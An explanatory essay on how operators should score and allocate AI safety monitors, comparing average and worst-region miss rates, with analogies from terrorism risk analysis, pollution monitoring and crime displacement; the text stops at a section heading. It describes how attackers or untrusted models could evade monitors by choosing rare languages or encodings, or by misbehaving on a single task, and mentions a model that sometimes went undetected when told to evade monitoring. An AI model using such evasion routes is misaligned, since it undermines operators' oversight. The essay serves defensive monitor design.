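# Monitoring AI Systems When Attackers Choose the Inputs That Monitors Read Worst

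## What monitors do and who tries to get past them

Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually also run monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's inputs, outputs or actions and flag suspicious ones. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions, but that training sometimes fails, and they rely on monitors to catch the failures.

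Monitors also fail, and they fail more often on some kinds of input than on others. A monitor may catch nearly every harmful request written in English but far fewer in a language that was rare in its training data. Someone who wants to avoid detection can choose the kind of input the monitor handles worst. An operator therefore has to find out which inputs those are, and then decide where to use a limited amount of extra checking.

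### What a monitor reads

The simplest arrangements have two checkpoints. For example, OpenAI's monitor for its image generator checks the text and pictures a user supplies and blocks the request if they break the rules. It then checks the finished image before the user sees it.

Monitors have more to read when the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task by using tools to run code, open web pages and edit files. OpenAI built a monitor for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, that reviews the agent's actions, the conversation's inputs and outputs, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, the monitor looks for signs that the agent has gone beyond what the user asked, for instance by moving sensitive data without authorization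 or making destructive changes. OpenAI applies the monitor to all outside use of Astra that involves tools and acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this takes significant compute.

A monitor can also read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to each word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a probe, a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that reading the activations takes almost no extra computation because the model has to compute them anyway.

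### What happens after a flag

A flag has no effect unless it triggers a response. A control protocol is the set of rules for what the monitor reads, what someone rechecks and what happens after a flag.

The strictest rule is to block a flagged action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that applies this rule when it detects a model trying to break out of a test environment. It also ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's less strict Astra monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up its work, and pauses or ends the conversation when it detects something potentially severe. In some products the user can then review what the agent did and decide whether to resume. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

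Other flags lead to more review. Microsoft sends its customers' flagged prompts and outputs for further automated or human review. OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person, and it can restrict or suspend those accounts.

All of these responses affect innocent users when the monitor flags them by mistake. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long agent tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

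Describing a monitor's quality therefore requires two numbers. The miss rate is the share of bad items that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a false alarm rate of 0.05% from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the system, compares this with 0.38% for the earlier version. A rate of 0.05% means 500 false alarms per million harmless queries, but it doesn't measure how many harmful queries got through.

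The two rates also trade off against each other. A typical classifier computes a score for each item and flags those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more bad items but interrupts more harmless ones.

### Why careful checks reach only part of the traffic

Accurate checking takes a lot of compute. Safety Reasoner, one of OpenAI's internal tools, is a reasoning model that works through how a written policy applies to a piece of content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, and that the method is hard to scale across all of a platform's content. Anthropic built a classifier that reads each output together with the input that prompted it. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful attacks by more than half but raised compute by 50%.

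Both companies settled on a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute reads everything and a more compute-intensive one reads only what the first picks out. Anthropic's first-stage probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger stage, according to a summary by United Nations University. The whole system adds roughly 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. In OpenAI's misuse monitors for Astra, fast classifiers pick out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model judges them.

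The proportions are similar when a company searches its old records. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in 2026 for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, and only those went to Claude for a closer reading.

A cascade saves money by sending the expensive stage only the items that the cheap stage flags. If the cheap classifier reads some language badly, it lets bad items in that language through unflagged, and the later stage never receives them, however good it is. Finding them requires a second check, in which a person or a trusted system inspects items the monitor did not flag. This inspection is more reliable than the monitor but costly, so an operator can usually afford it only for a sample. Most second checks find nothing, because nearly all unflagged items are harmless.

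The sample size may differ between kinds of traffic. A region is a class of inputs or outputs that share a trait such as language, encoding or format. Coverage is the probability that an item in a region receives the second check.

Developers seldom publish such figures, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the rates at which two automated monitors sample Anthropic's internal traffic after the fact. One reads every output from common agent set-ups in which the model reasons at length. The other runs on a newer model and reads prompts as well as outputs. It covers 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of most of what remains. After further filtering, about 50 cases a week reach a human researcher.

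These are sampling rates for a monitor, whereas coverage, as just defined, applies to items that a monitor has already passed. Both involve the same budget problem. Anthropic samples some kinds of traffic at more than a thousand times the rate of others, presumably because it judged them riskier.

### An invented example with four regions

Suppose an operator has sorted its traffic into four regions and knows the monitor's miss rate in each. The figures below are invented.

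| Region | Contents | Share of traffic | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | English prose | 80% | 2% |
| B | Other widely used languages | 15% | 5% |
| C | Languages with little training data | 4% | 30% |
| D | Rare formats and encodings | 1% | 60% |

Of every 100 bad items in Region C, the monitor flags 70 and misses 30. If the second check has 20% coverage there and never errs, it finds 6 of the 30, and 24 get past both layers. In general, if *m* is the miss rate and *c* the coverage, the share of bad items that gets past both layers is *m*(1 − *c*). If the second check catches only a fraction *q* of the bad items it inspects, the share rises to *m*(1 − *qc*).

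Regions C and D together make up 5% of the invented traffic, so an operator who looked only at an overall figure could easily miss them.

### Three causes of a missed item

Some misses happen by chance. Even in Region A of the invented example, the monitor misses 2 bad items in 100. Two requests can mean the same thing and differ only by a phrase, yet one happens to score just under the threshold. Nobody planned the miss, and it isn't evidence of a particular weakness in the monitor. Better training makes such errors rarer. Lowering the threshold does too, but it causes more false alarms.

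A monitor's misses cluster in the kinds of input it was poorly trained on. To train a traditional safety classifier, as OpenAI describes the method, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns the rule from what the unsafe ones have in common. It is never given the written policy, so if hardly any of the examples are in Yoruba, it has little basis for classifying Yoruba text.

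Microsoft trained and tested its content safety models specifically in eight languages: English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality might vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing. Its notice gives no miss rates, so a customer with many Polish users has to measure the gap in quality to know whether it is trivial or large.

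Monitors that reason from a written policy depend less on labelled examples, which should help. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, and a reasoning monitor presumably handles a language only as well as its underlying model does.

Misses of this kind can happen without anyone trying to evade the monitor. A person may send a harmful request in a Region C language simply because they speak it at home. The remaining cause is a strategic attacker, a model or person who uses what they know about the defence to choose where to act. Such an attacker changes the number of bad items that arrive in Region D, while the monitor's miss rate there stays at 60% in the invented example. Past traffic is a poor guide to that number because it may date from before anyone looked for the gap.

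An operator often cannot tell from a single missed item in Region D whether the sender chose the format to avoid the monitor or had some ordinary reason to use it. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) considers how to spread a limited number of reviewers over areas such as coding, medicine and law. Its model allows for both possibilities, because the opponent can represent either an attacker who exploits lightly monitored areas or uncertainty about where failures occur. The paper proposes using Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a randomized use of limited resources and an attacker then picks a target.

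### What a user can choose and what a model can choose

*Path to Astra* separates two routes to severe harm. In one, malicious people use the model. In the other, the model takes unauthorized actions without a malicious user. The same monitor may guard against both, but a person and a model have different options.

A human user controls the language, encoding, format and wording of the input. The user can send any kind of input that the service accepts, even kinds that are rare in ordinary traffic. The user does not write the output, but can ask for it in a particular language or form.

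The operator also has to plan for a second possible attacker, an untrusted model. An AI model is untrusted if its operator cannot rule out that it is working against the operator's aims, so an untrusted model may be well behaved. OpenAI's results for Astra illustrate why a developer might stay cautious about a model that tests well. In the company's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions, but it sometimes went undetected when testers instructed it to evade monitoring.

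Users and operators generally choose the inputs an untrusted model receives. The model controls the form of its output, but only within limits, because answering a plain English question in a rare encoding would fail the user and draw attention to the model. It can also choose which task to misbehave on. A model that handles thousands of tasks a day could behave well on all but one, and a test on a random sample would then probably find nothing wrong.

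An operator therefore has to fill in a table like the one above twice, once for inputs and once for outputs. It needs to know which input regions the service accepts and which forms of output are natural for its tasks. In the invented example, any user can send a Region D input on any day. A model can produce a Region D output without looking odd only when the task calls for a rare format, so an operator who knows which tasks do can raise coverage on them.

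## Choosing the score: average detection or the worst region

An operator often has to reduce a table of regions and miss rates to one number to help decide whether a monitor is good enough to run or whether a new version is better than the old one. The obvious choice is the average miss rate over all bad items. The alternative is the worst-region miss rate, the highest in any region after any second checks. In the invented example, the worst-region miss rate is more than 14 times the average, and lowering it would take different work from lowering the average.

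### Where the gap comes from

Let *w* be the share of all bad items that arrive in a region and *m* the monitor's miss rate there. The average miss rate is the sum of *w* × *m* over all regions. Operators seldom know *w*, since they haven't found all the bad items, and the convenient substitute is the region's share of total traffic. With the invented figures that gives

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0415,

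or 4.15%. Region D adds only 0.6 percentage points to the total. Region A adds 1.6, although the monitor reads it best.

The substitute works only if bad items are spread across regions in the same proportions as ordinary traffic. If an attacker sends everything in Region D, the monitor misses 60% of it. No other mix of regions would give a higher miss rate, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. The worst-region miss rate is therefore the average miss rate when the attacker picks the weights.

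Real traffic presumably contains both kinds of sender. If a fraction *s* of bad items comes from people who deliberately choose Region D, and the rest are distributed across regions like the overall traffic, the monitor misses a fraction 0.60*s* + 0.0415(1 − *s*) of bad items. This miss rate doubles from 4.15% to 8.3% when *s* is only 7.4%.

The choice of score also affects what a team fixes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team has time either to halve the miss rate in Region A, from 2% to 1%, or to halve it in Region D, from 60% to 30%. The Region A project lowers the average miss rate by 0.8 percentage points and the Region D project lowers it by 0.3, so a team judged on the average would work on Region A and leave the miss rate at 60% in Region D, the attacker's best option.

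Theorists who want guarantees also work with the worst case. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a paper on attacks spread over a sequence of requests, describes an imperfect monitor by its worst-case miss and false alarm rates. The paper's bound on the chance of a safety failure therefore holds for every malicious attacker and strategy. An average miss rate can't support such a bound because it holds only for a particular mix of inputs.

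The worst-region miss rate depends on where the operator draws the boundaries between regions. If the divisions are fine enough, some region will consist of a single item that the monitor misses, and the score will be 100%. Small test samples can also inflate the rate, since the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

It also treats a miss in one region as being as harmful as a miss in any other. An attacker cares about the miss rate multiplied by what success is worth, and success may be worth less in rare formats because a model that handles them badly may give poor help. If success in Region D were worth a third as much as elsewhere, the attacker would value it at 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and would do better to choose Region C, at 0.3. An operator who has reason to think harm varies this much should account for it in the score.

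### Five acts in a row

Some harmful projects take several requests, and an untrusted model may need several unauthorized steps to achieve anything. If the monitor misses each act independently with probability *m*, it misses *n* acts in a row with probability *m*ⁿ. At the average miss rate, the chance of missing five acts in a row is 0.0415⁵, or about 1 in 8 million. In Region D, it is 0.6⁵, which is 7.8%, or about 1 in 13. The Region D miss probability is therefore more than 600,000 times the average for five acts, compared with 14 times for one.

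The figure of 1 in 8 million is far too low even for people who aren't trying to evade the monitor. It assumes that each act falls in a new, randomly drawn region, but most people keep to one language and a few formats. If a sender draws one region at random, in proportion to traffic, and stays there, the chance of five misses is the sum of *w* × *m*⁵ over the regions. This comes to 0.087%, or about 1 in 1,100. Region D contributes almost nine tenths of that total, though it carries only 1% of the traffic.

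Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make systems reliable by running several independently written versions of a program. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (1985). In their model, independently written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* later showed that choosing an input and choosing a program play symmetric roles in the model. The reasoning about many programs reading one hard input therefore also applies to one monitor reading many inputs of the same hard kind.

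Misses may not be independent inside Region D either. Suppose the monitor misses 60% of the region's bad items because it can't decode their formats, and catches everything in the other formats. A sender who picks a format at random and keeps to it gets all five acts through with probability 60%, instead of 7.8%. A sender who already knows which formats the monitor can't decode always gets through. Dependence can also help the operator. A monitor that reads a whole conversation may be more likely to flag the fifth act than the first, in which case 7.8% is too high. An operator can test for these effects by running whole sequences through the monitor and counting how often it flags nothing, instead of multiplying single-item miss rates.

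The same caution applies to adding a second monitor. If two monitors each miss 60% of bad items in Region D, 36% get past both when their misses are independent, but 60% do when they miss the same items. When both monitors are language models, evidence from other tasks suggests that their misses would overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one of its two datasets, two models would pick the same wrong answer 12.7% of the time by chance, and every pair did so more often. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so using better models may not reduce the overlap.

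In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

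None of these experiments involved safety monitors. With monitors, unlike in the legal test, an operator can act on a flag from any one of them, so a single model that reads the format correctly is enough to catch the item. However, false alarms from all the monitors add up. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* offers some support for combining monitors of different kinds, because in its model, developing software versions by diverse methods makes them less likely to fail together.

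### Defending against chance and against a strategist

The choice between an average and a worst case predates AI monitoring. Governments face it when they divide money between protection from natural disasters and from terrorists, and most of the useful theory comes from work on that problem.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves the problem of dividing a limited resource among several sites, both when threats arise by chance and when a strategist chooses the target. It assumes that damage at a site falls linearly as the site receives more of the resource. The best policy against chance concentrates the resource on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against a strategist spreads it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of giving each site a share in proportion to its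 size or risk.

The two hypothetical engineering projects fit this pattern. The work on Region A does more good when harm follows the traffic, while the work on Region D does more good when an attacker chooses the inputs. In the attacker's case, Region D should stop having priority once it is no worse than Region C. A team that divided its time by traffic share would spend 80% of it on Region A and 1% on Region D, which would barely help against the attacker.

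A strategic attacker does more damage than a random one to an unprepared defender, but defences can also reduce the loss more, because the defender can predict the targets. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) measured "defensibility", roughly how much a defence reduces the loss, for ten cities whose expected property losses were very unequal. Averaged over different numbers of defended cities, defensibility was 53% against an attacker who picked the most valuable undefended city. It was under 9% against random attacks, which mostly hit undefended places.

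This holds for the monitor too. Halving the miss rate in Region D halves a strategic attacker's chance of success but lowers the average miss rate by only 0.3 points.

### An attacker who does research first

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows only what the operator knows. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows what can go wrong when the attacker knows more than the operator.

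In one example, an attacker can strike one of two port cities, Port X or Port Y. Both sides start out believing that an attack would have a 30% chance of success at Port X and a 60% chance at Port Y. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one port, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which would cut them to 200,000 at either port. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks the port with the better odds.

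Suppose the attacker can find out whether an attack on Port Y would work before he chooses a port. With probability 60% he learns that it would, and goes ahead. With probability 40% he learns that it wouldn't, and he tries Port X, where he still has a 30% chance. In a conventional analysis, which leaves out this possibility, the attacker will choose Port Y because it has the better odds, so the defender should put everything there.

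Defending only Port Y now saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, because it saves nobody when the attacker switches to Port X. Splitting the budget saves an expected 576,000 lives, with 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 from the cases where he attacks Port Y and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 from those where he switches.

The result depends on what the research can reveal. Brown and Cox also consider weak research, which might move the 60% estimate to 80% or 40% and the 30% estimate to 35% or 25%. Port Y remains the better bet whatever the attacker learns, so the conventional answer is correct. In another variant he can learn for certain whether each attack would work, and prefers Port X if both would. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

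| What the attacker can learn for certain | All of the budget on Port Y | Budget split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on Port Y would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't assign one correct probability to an attack on Port X, because it could be 0%, 40% or 30%. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, in which the defender lists the probabilities consistent with what they know and chooses the action with the smallest worst expected loss. In this example, that action is the split, with a worst expected loss of 144,000 deaths compared with 342,000.

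When the target is a monitor, the attacker's equivalent of research is learning whether the monitor can read a particular format. The operator's 60% miss rate for Region D is an average over many formats, so an attacker who knows more than the operator about individual formats can evade the monitor more than 60% of the time. The worst-region miss rate is therefore a worst case only at the level of detail the operator has measured.

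Brown and Cox's other main example is a warning about miss rates taken from past incidents. They invent a record of attacks by two groups:

| Attackers | Type 1 attacks that succeeded | Type 2 attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds about twice as often with type 2 attacks as with type 1. In the bottom row's totals, however, type 1 attacks are four times as likely to succeed, because the elite attackers nearly always used them. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen defences against type 1. If this pushes everyone to type 2, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

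An operator could make the same mistake with logs. If most of the bad items in rare formats came from unskilled people, the recorded miss rate for those formats may be low, and it would rise once skilled people started using them. The operator can avoid this by testing every region with items written to the same standard of skill.

### The case for estimating attack probabilities

Brown and Cox were criticizing a method that the US Department of Homeland Security had used in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in 2006. The method, probabilistic risk analysis, is a family of techniques developed for engineered systems such as nuclear reactors. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the assessment and advised the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch its preparations. Five scientists, including Brown, pressed for changes in a journal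 commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They start from a common formula in which risk is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the consequences. If we use a region's share of traffic as the first term and its miss rate as the second, and treat all successes as equally harmful, the sum over regions is the average miss rate. Their argument is therefore also the best argument for scoring a monitor by its average, provided the operator chooses the weights carefully.

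They make a good case that refusing to estimate causes problems. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". State Department readers took this to mean odds far below the 65% that Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, had in mind. When Kent asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%, a disagreement that a number would have exposed.

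On adaptive attackers, Ezell and colleagues reply that every probability depends on the analyst's current knowledge, and that there is "no fundamental difference" here between terrorism and natural hazards. The analyst estimates probabilities given today's defences and reassesses them when the defences change. They add that defenders often can't tell whether an attacker has noticed a new defence, let alone reacted to it. A model in which the attacker always finds the best option may therefore be wrong too. They favour using several methods side by side, including game theory.

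Brown and Cox answer that, unlike an earthquake forecast, an estimate of how likely an attack is can change that likelihood. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the one ranked third.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't use knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim. They also cited an evaluation of a US military system for predicting crises. Simple models that relied heavily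 on recent history came close to the 80% accuracy target, but a model built only on recent history will miss every new outbreak of conflict.

Brown and Cox are right about the general claim. Reassessing as one goes poses a further difficulty for a monitor, because its operator learns about bad items mainly by catching them. The monitor catches 40% of bad items in the invented Region D, so the operator would learn that attackers had moved there more slowly than if they had moved to any other region. But Ezell and Collins had a fair point in asking about real problems, because a counterexample can't establish how often the average leads to a bad decision or how bad the decision is.

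### When the average is the right score

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, get closer to an answer by allowing for both kinds of attacker. In their model, a government divides $675 million, the size of a 2004 grant programme, among 47 US urban areas. With some probability the attacker is strategic, sees how the government has divided the money, and strikes where the expected loss is greatest. Otherwise he chooses a target according to fixed probabilities that the government knows. The overall expected loss is a blend of a worst case and an average, like the mixed miss rate for Region D.

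Shan and Zhuang then compared two mistaken governments, one certain that the attacker was strategic and one certain that he wasn't. Ignoring a strategic attacker can be very expensive, while planning for one unnecessarily usually wastes only a little money. In the main examples, the government that planned for a strategic attacker lost no more than the other as long as the chance of a non-strategic attacker was below 73%. When they varied the budget, this threshold stayed above 58%, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases.

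The 73% figure is for those cities, where New York alone accounts for more than half of the total expected property loss. The same comparison is more lopsided for the two invented engineering projects. Fixing Region D is better by 30 points against a strategic attacker (60% down to 30%), while fixing Region A is better by half a point against everyone else. If *s* is the share of bad items that come from strategic attackers, Region D is the better project whenever 30*s* exceeds 0.5(1 − *s*), which happens once *s* passes about 1.6%, or one bad item in 60. To prefer the Region A project, an operator would need to be very confident that almost no bad items came from strategic attackers.

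That confidence is sometimes reasonable. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction didn't choose the format to escape notice. Such accidents are similar to earthquakes and tornadoes, for which Brown and Cox themselves accept the traditional method. The weights should then be each region's share of accidents, which may differ from its share of traffic. If the agent makes mistakes more often in rare formats, Region D should get a weight above its 1% share of traffic.

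The average also suits most questions about ordinary users. Harmless users don't pick a region for its false alarm rate, so multiplying the average false alarm rate by the volume of harmless traffic gives the number of interruptions and the load on reviewers. But the average is a poor guide to what any particular group experiences. If the monitor wrongly stops one harmless request in 20 in Region C, people who write in those languages will find the product irritating even if the average is low.

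Finally, some attackers can't choose their inputs, or can choose them only within limits. If a model's tasks call only for English and other widely used languages, its operator can score the monitor on the worst region the model can reach, which in the invented example is Region B at 5%. An operator that accepts Region D inputs from the public should expect a score of 60%.

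## Checking whether watched parties move to what is not watched

The argument for scoring a monitor by its worst region assumes that some people or models will find that region and use it. Researchers have tested similar assumptions on polluters, terrorists and burglars. They found that almost all of the activity shifted to what was not watched in one case, and very little did in others, so an operator needs to know which case its attackers resemble.

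### Air pollution on unwatched days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter industrial permits, and their states can lose federal highway money. Many ground stations measure the particles by drawing air through a filter, which a technician collects and a laboratory analyses. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this cost about $41,000 a year for a station that ran every day and $21,000 for one that ran one day in six. Hundreds of stations therefore ran one day in six, on dates that the EPA published in advance.

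Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the five days in six when stations were not running. The satellite measures haze every morning in squares 10 kilometres across. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 stations from 2001 to 2013. Weather and business don't follow a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between them probably comes from the monitoring schedule. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekends and weekdays.

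Around stations that ran every day, Zou found no gap between the same two sets of dates, as we would expect if the schedule caused the main gap. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3% to 1.8%, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the main one.

A stronger test uses 490 stations that closed. After a station closed, the EPA's calendar still marked the same dates, but nobody was measuring on them. The gap around these stations was 2.1% while they operated and disappeared once they closed.

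Compared with places where the station stayed open, places where it closed saw pollution rise by about 2.3% on the former monitoring days and hardly change on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days without shifting the pollution to unmonitored ones. Similarly, a sender might behave well whenever a second check by an AI monitor's operator seems likely. No bad behaviour moves to another region, but the checked sample makes the unchecked traffic look better than it is.

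The gap averaged 1.6% but varied widely. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when the level had been far below it. The ability to respond also mattered. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which run at about 60% of capacity and can presumably shift production by a day. Coal power plants often run around the clock and can't shift production cheaply.

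Local governments may have helped. When they expect bad air, they issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

These results support the premise that watched parties move to what is not watched, but only for parties with a motive, some room to adjust and a published monitoring schedule. The 1.6% is also a share of pollution, so an operator can't use it to estimate what share of attackers would respond to a monitor. An operator who looked for a response across all traffic could easily miss one that came from a few highly motivated senders.

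### Two kinds of offline day

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) examined 1,187 stations from 2014 to 2020 and found larger gaps between pollution levels when stations were offline and when they were running. Fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when stations on a one-day-in-three schedule were offline. It was about 4% higher when daily stations were offline, although daily stations have no scheduled days off for polluters to exploit.

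The 4% may not contradict Zou, because the two studies compared different days. Zou used daily stations that were running to compare the dates when a one-day-in-six station would have run with the dates it would have skipped. The Inspector General compared days when a daily station reported data with days when it didn't, for instance because of maintenance or a fault.

A factory can't time its emissions to a breakdown it doesn't know about, so strategic polluters are an unlikely explanation for the 4%. An ordinary cause, such as wildfire smoke, could produce it by both dirtying the air and disrupting the equipment. The Inspector General's regression had only one explanatory variable, whether the station was online, and didn't control for weather or season or exclude wildfires. Its pollution estimates also relied partly on ground monitors, so they might shift when a monitor is off even if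 the air doesn't change.

The same problems could inflate the 9%. Subtracting the 4% wouldn't correct for them, because most offline days at a one-day-in-three station are scheduled, while those at a daily station aren't. Zou estimated the gap for the one-day-in-three schedule at under 0.3%, which wasn't statistically significant, although a gap was detectable around stations far from any daily one. Zou's estimate is the more reliable guide to how polluters behave because it controls for season and weather and uses a measure of pollution that doesn't depend on the stations.

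The results for individual stations make the 4% look even less like a general pattern. Of 609 daily stations, 22 had significantly dirtier air when offline and 24 had significantly cleaner air. But of the 423 stations with intermittent schedules, 151 had dirtier air when offline and 17 had cleaner air. The EPA Office of Inspector General said that its analysis didn't indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it didn't share, didn't support the findings, but it agreed to stop publishing the calendar.

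There is also a strategic explanation for the 4% that doesn't involve polluters. State and local agencies run the stations and have reasons to avoid recording bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) studied a Jersey City monitor that people suspected officials of shutting down during a 2013 traffic jam. The monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Applying the same method to more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. A preliminary EPA analysis in 2022 found no general tendency for data to go missing on dirty days, but did find one at 79 of 1,343 fine-particle stations.

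AI monitoring has both planned and unplanned gaps. The operator chooses to leave some traffic without a second check, and the monitor fails to process other items because it crashes or runs out of time. If the unprocessed items include more bad ones than usual, someone may be causing the failures on purpose, or long and unusual inputs may be both riskier and harder to process. The operator should record the two groups separately, because signs that attackers are exploiting one gap are little evidence that they are exploiting the other.

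### Metal detectors and other kinds of attack

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied attackers who had a strong motive and several methods to choose from. They used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They modeled how the number of attacks of each type depended on recent numbers of all types, and tested whether those numbers changed after a new policy.

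Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings and assassinations increased. So did barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside hostage. Stronger embassy defences similarly led to fewer barricade missions and more assassinations in the long run.

Some types of attack also rose and fell together. The metal detectors reduced incidents involving diplomats as well as hijackings, so a defence against one type of attack can also reduce others.

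CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime policies, reports pooled results from a 2006 review of five studies of airport security, mostly from the early 1970s. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect on all attacks wasn't statistically significant.

This is the closest of these cases to the strategic attacker in a security game, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from five studies. Four of them used data from within the same two decades, so they largely analysed the same history. Other things also changed in those years, and a before-and-after study can't easily distinguish a hijacker who turned to kidnapping from a new group that would have kidnapped people anyway. The totals also count a hijacking and an assassination as one attack each, so they don't show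 whether the harm stayed the same.

### Crime around the corner

Critics of concentrated policing similarly predict that if the police focus on one street, criminals will move to the next. Criminologists call this displacement. When crime instead falls in places the police didn't target as well, they call it diffusion of benefits.

Reviews of the evidence mostly contradict the critics. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of policing focused on small, high-crime areas. Of the 78 tests in those studies, 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant, including in the randomized experiments. Where researchers also measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise.

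These studies covered small areas, so they might have missed crime that moved farther away. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviews 43 studies of larger areas and concludes that displacement was uncommon there too.

CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* reports displacement more often. It covers a wider range of measures, including cameras, lighting and locks, in studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 found some sign of it, and 30 of the 33 that looked for diffusion found signs of that.

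These counts are compatible with the other reviews, because a study counts towards the 38 even if only a little crime moved. The 30 out of 33 may also overstate how often diffusion occurs. A study that measures crime in neighbouring streets can detect either a rise or a fall, but some researchers may have mentioned diffusion only when they found it.

Many of the underlying studies are also weak. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes an analysis of 102 evaluations and warns that many had designs that couldn't support confident conclusions. Most also didn't let anyone compare how much crime was displaced with how much was prevented, which matters most when deciding whether a measure was worthwhile.

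Together, the reviews are good evidence that prevention doesn't simply move crime elsewhere. If all the prevented crime had moved, there would have been no net reduction, and the fall in nearby crime would be hard to explain. But the reviews don't rule out some displacement, and Braga and colleagues cite a study that found a modest amount.

### Which case a monitor resembles

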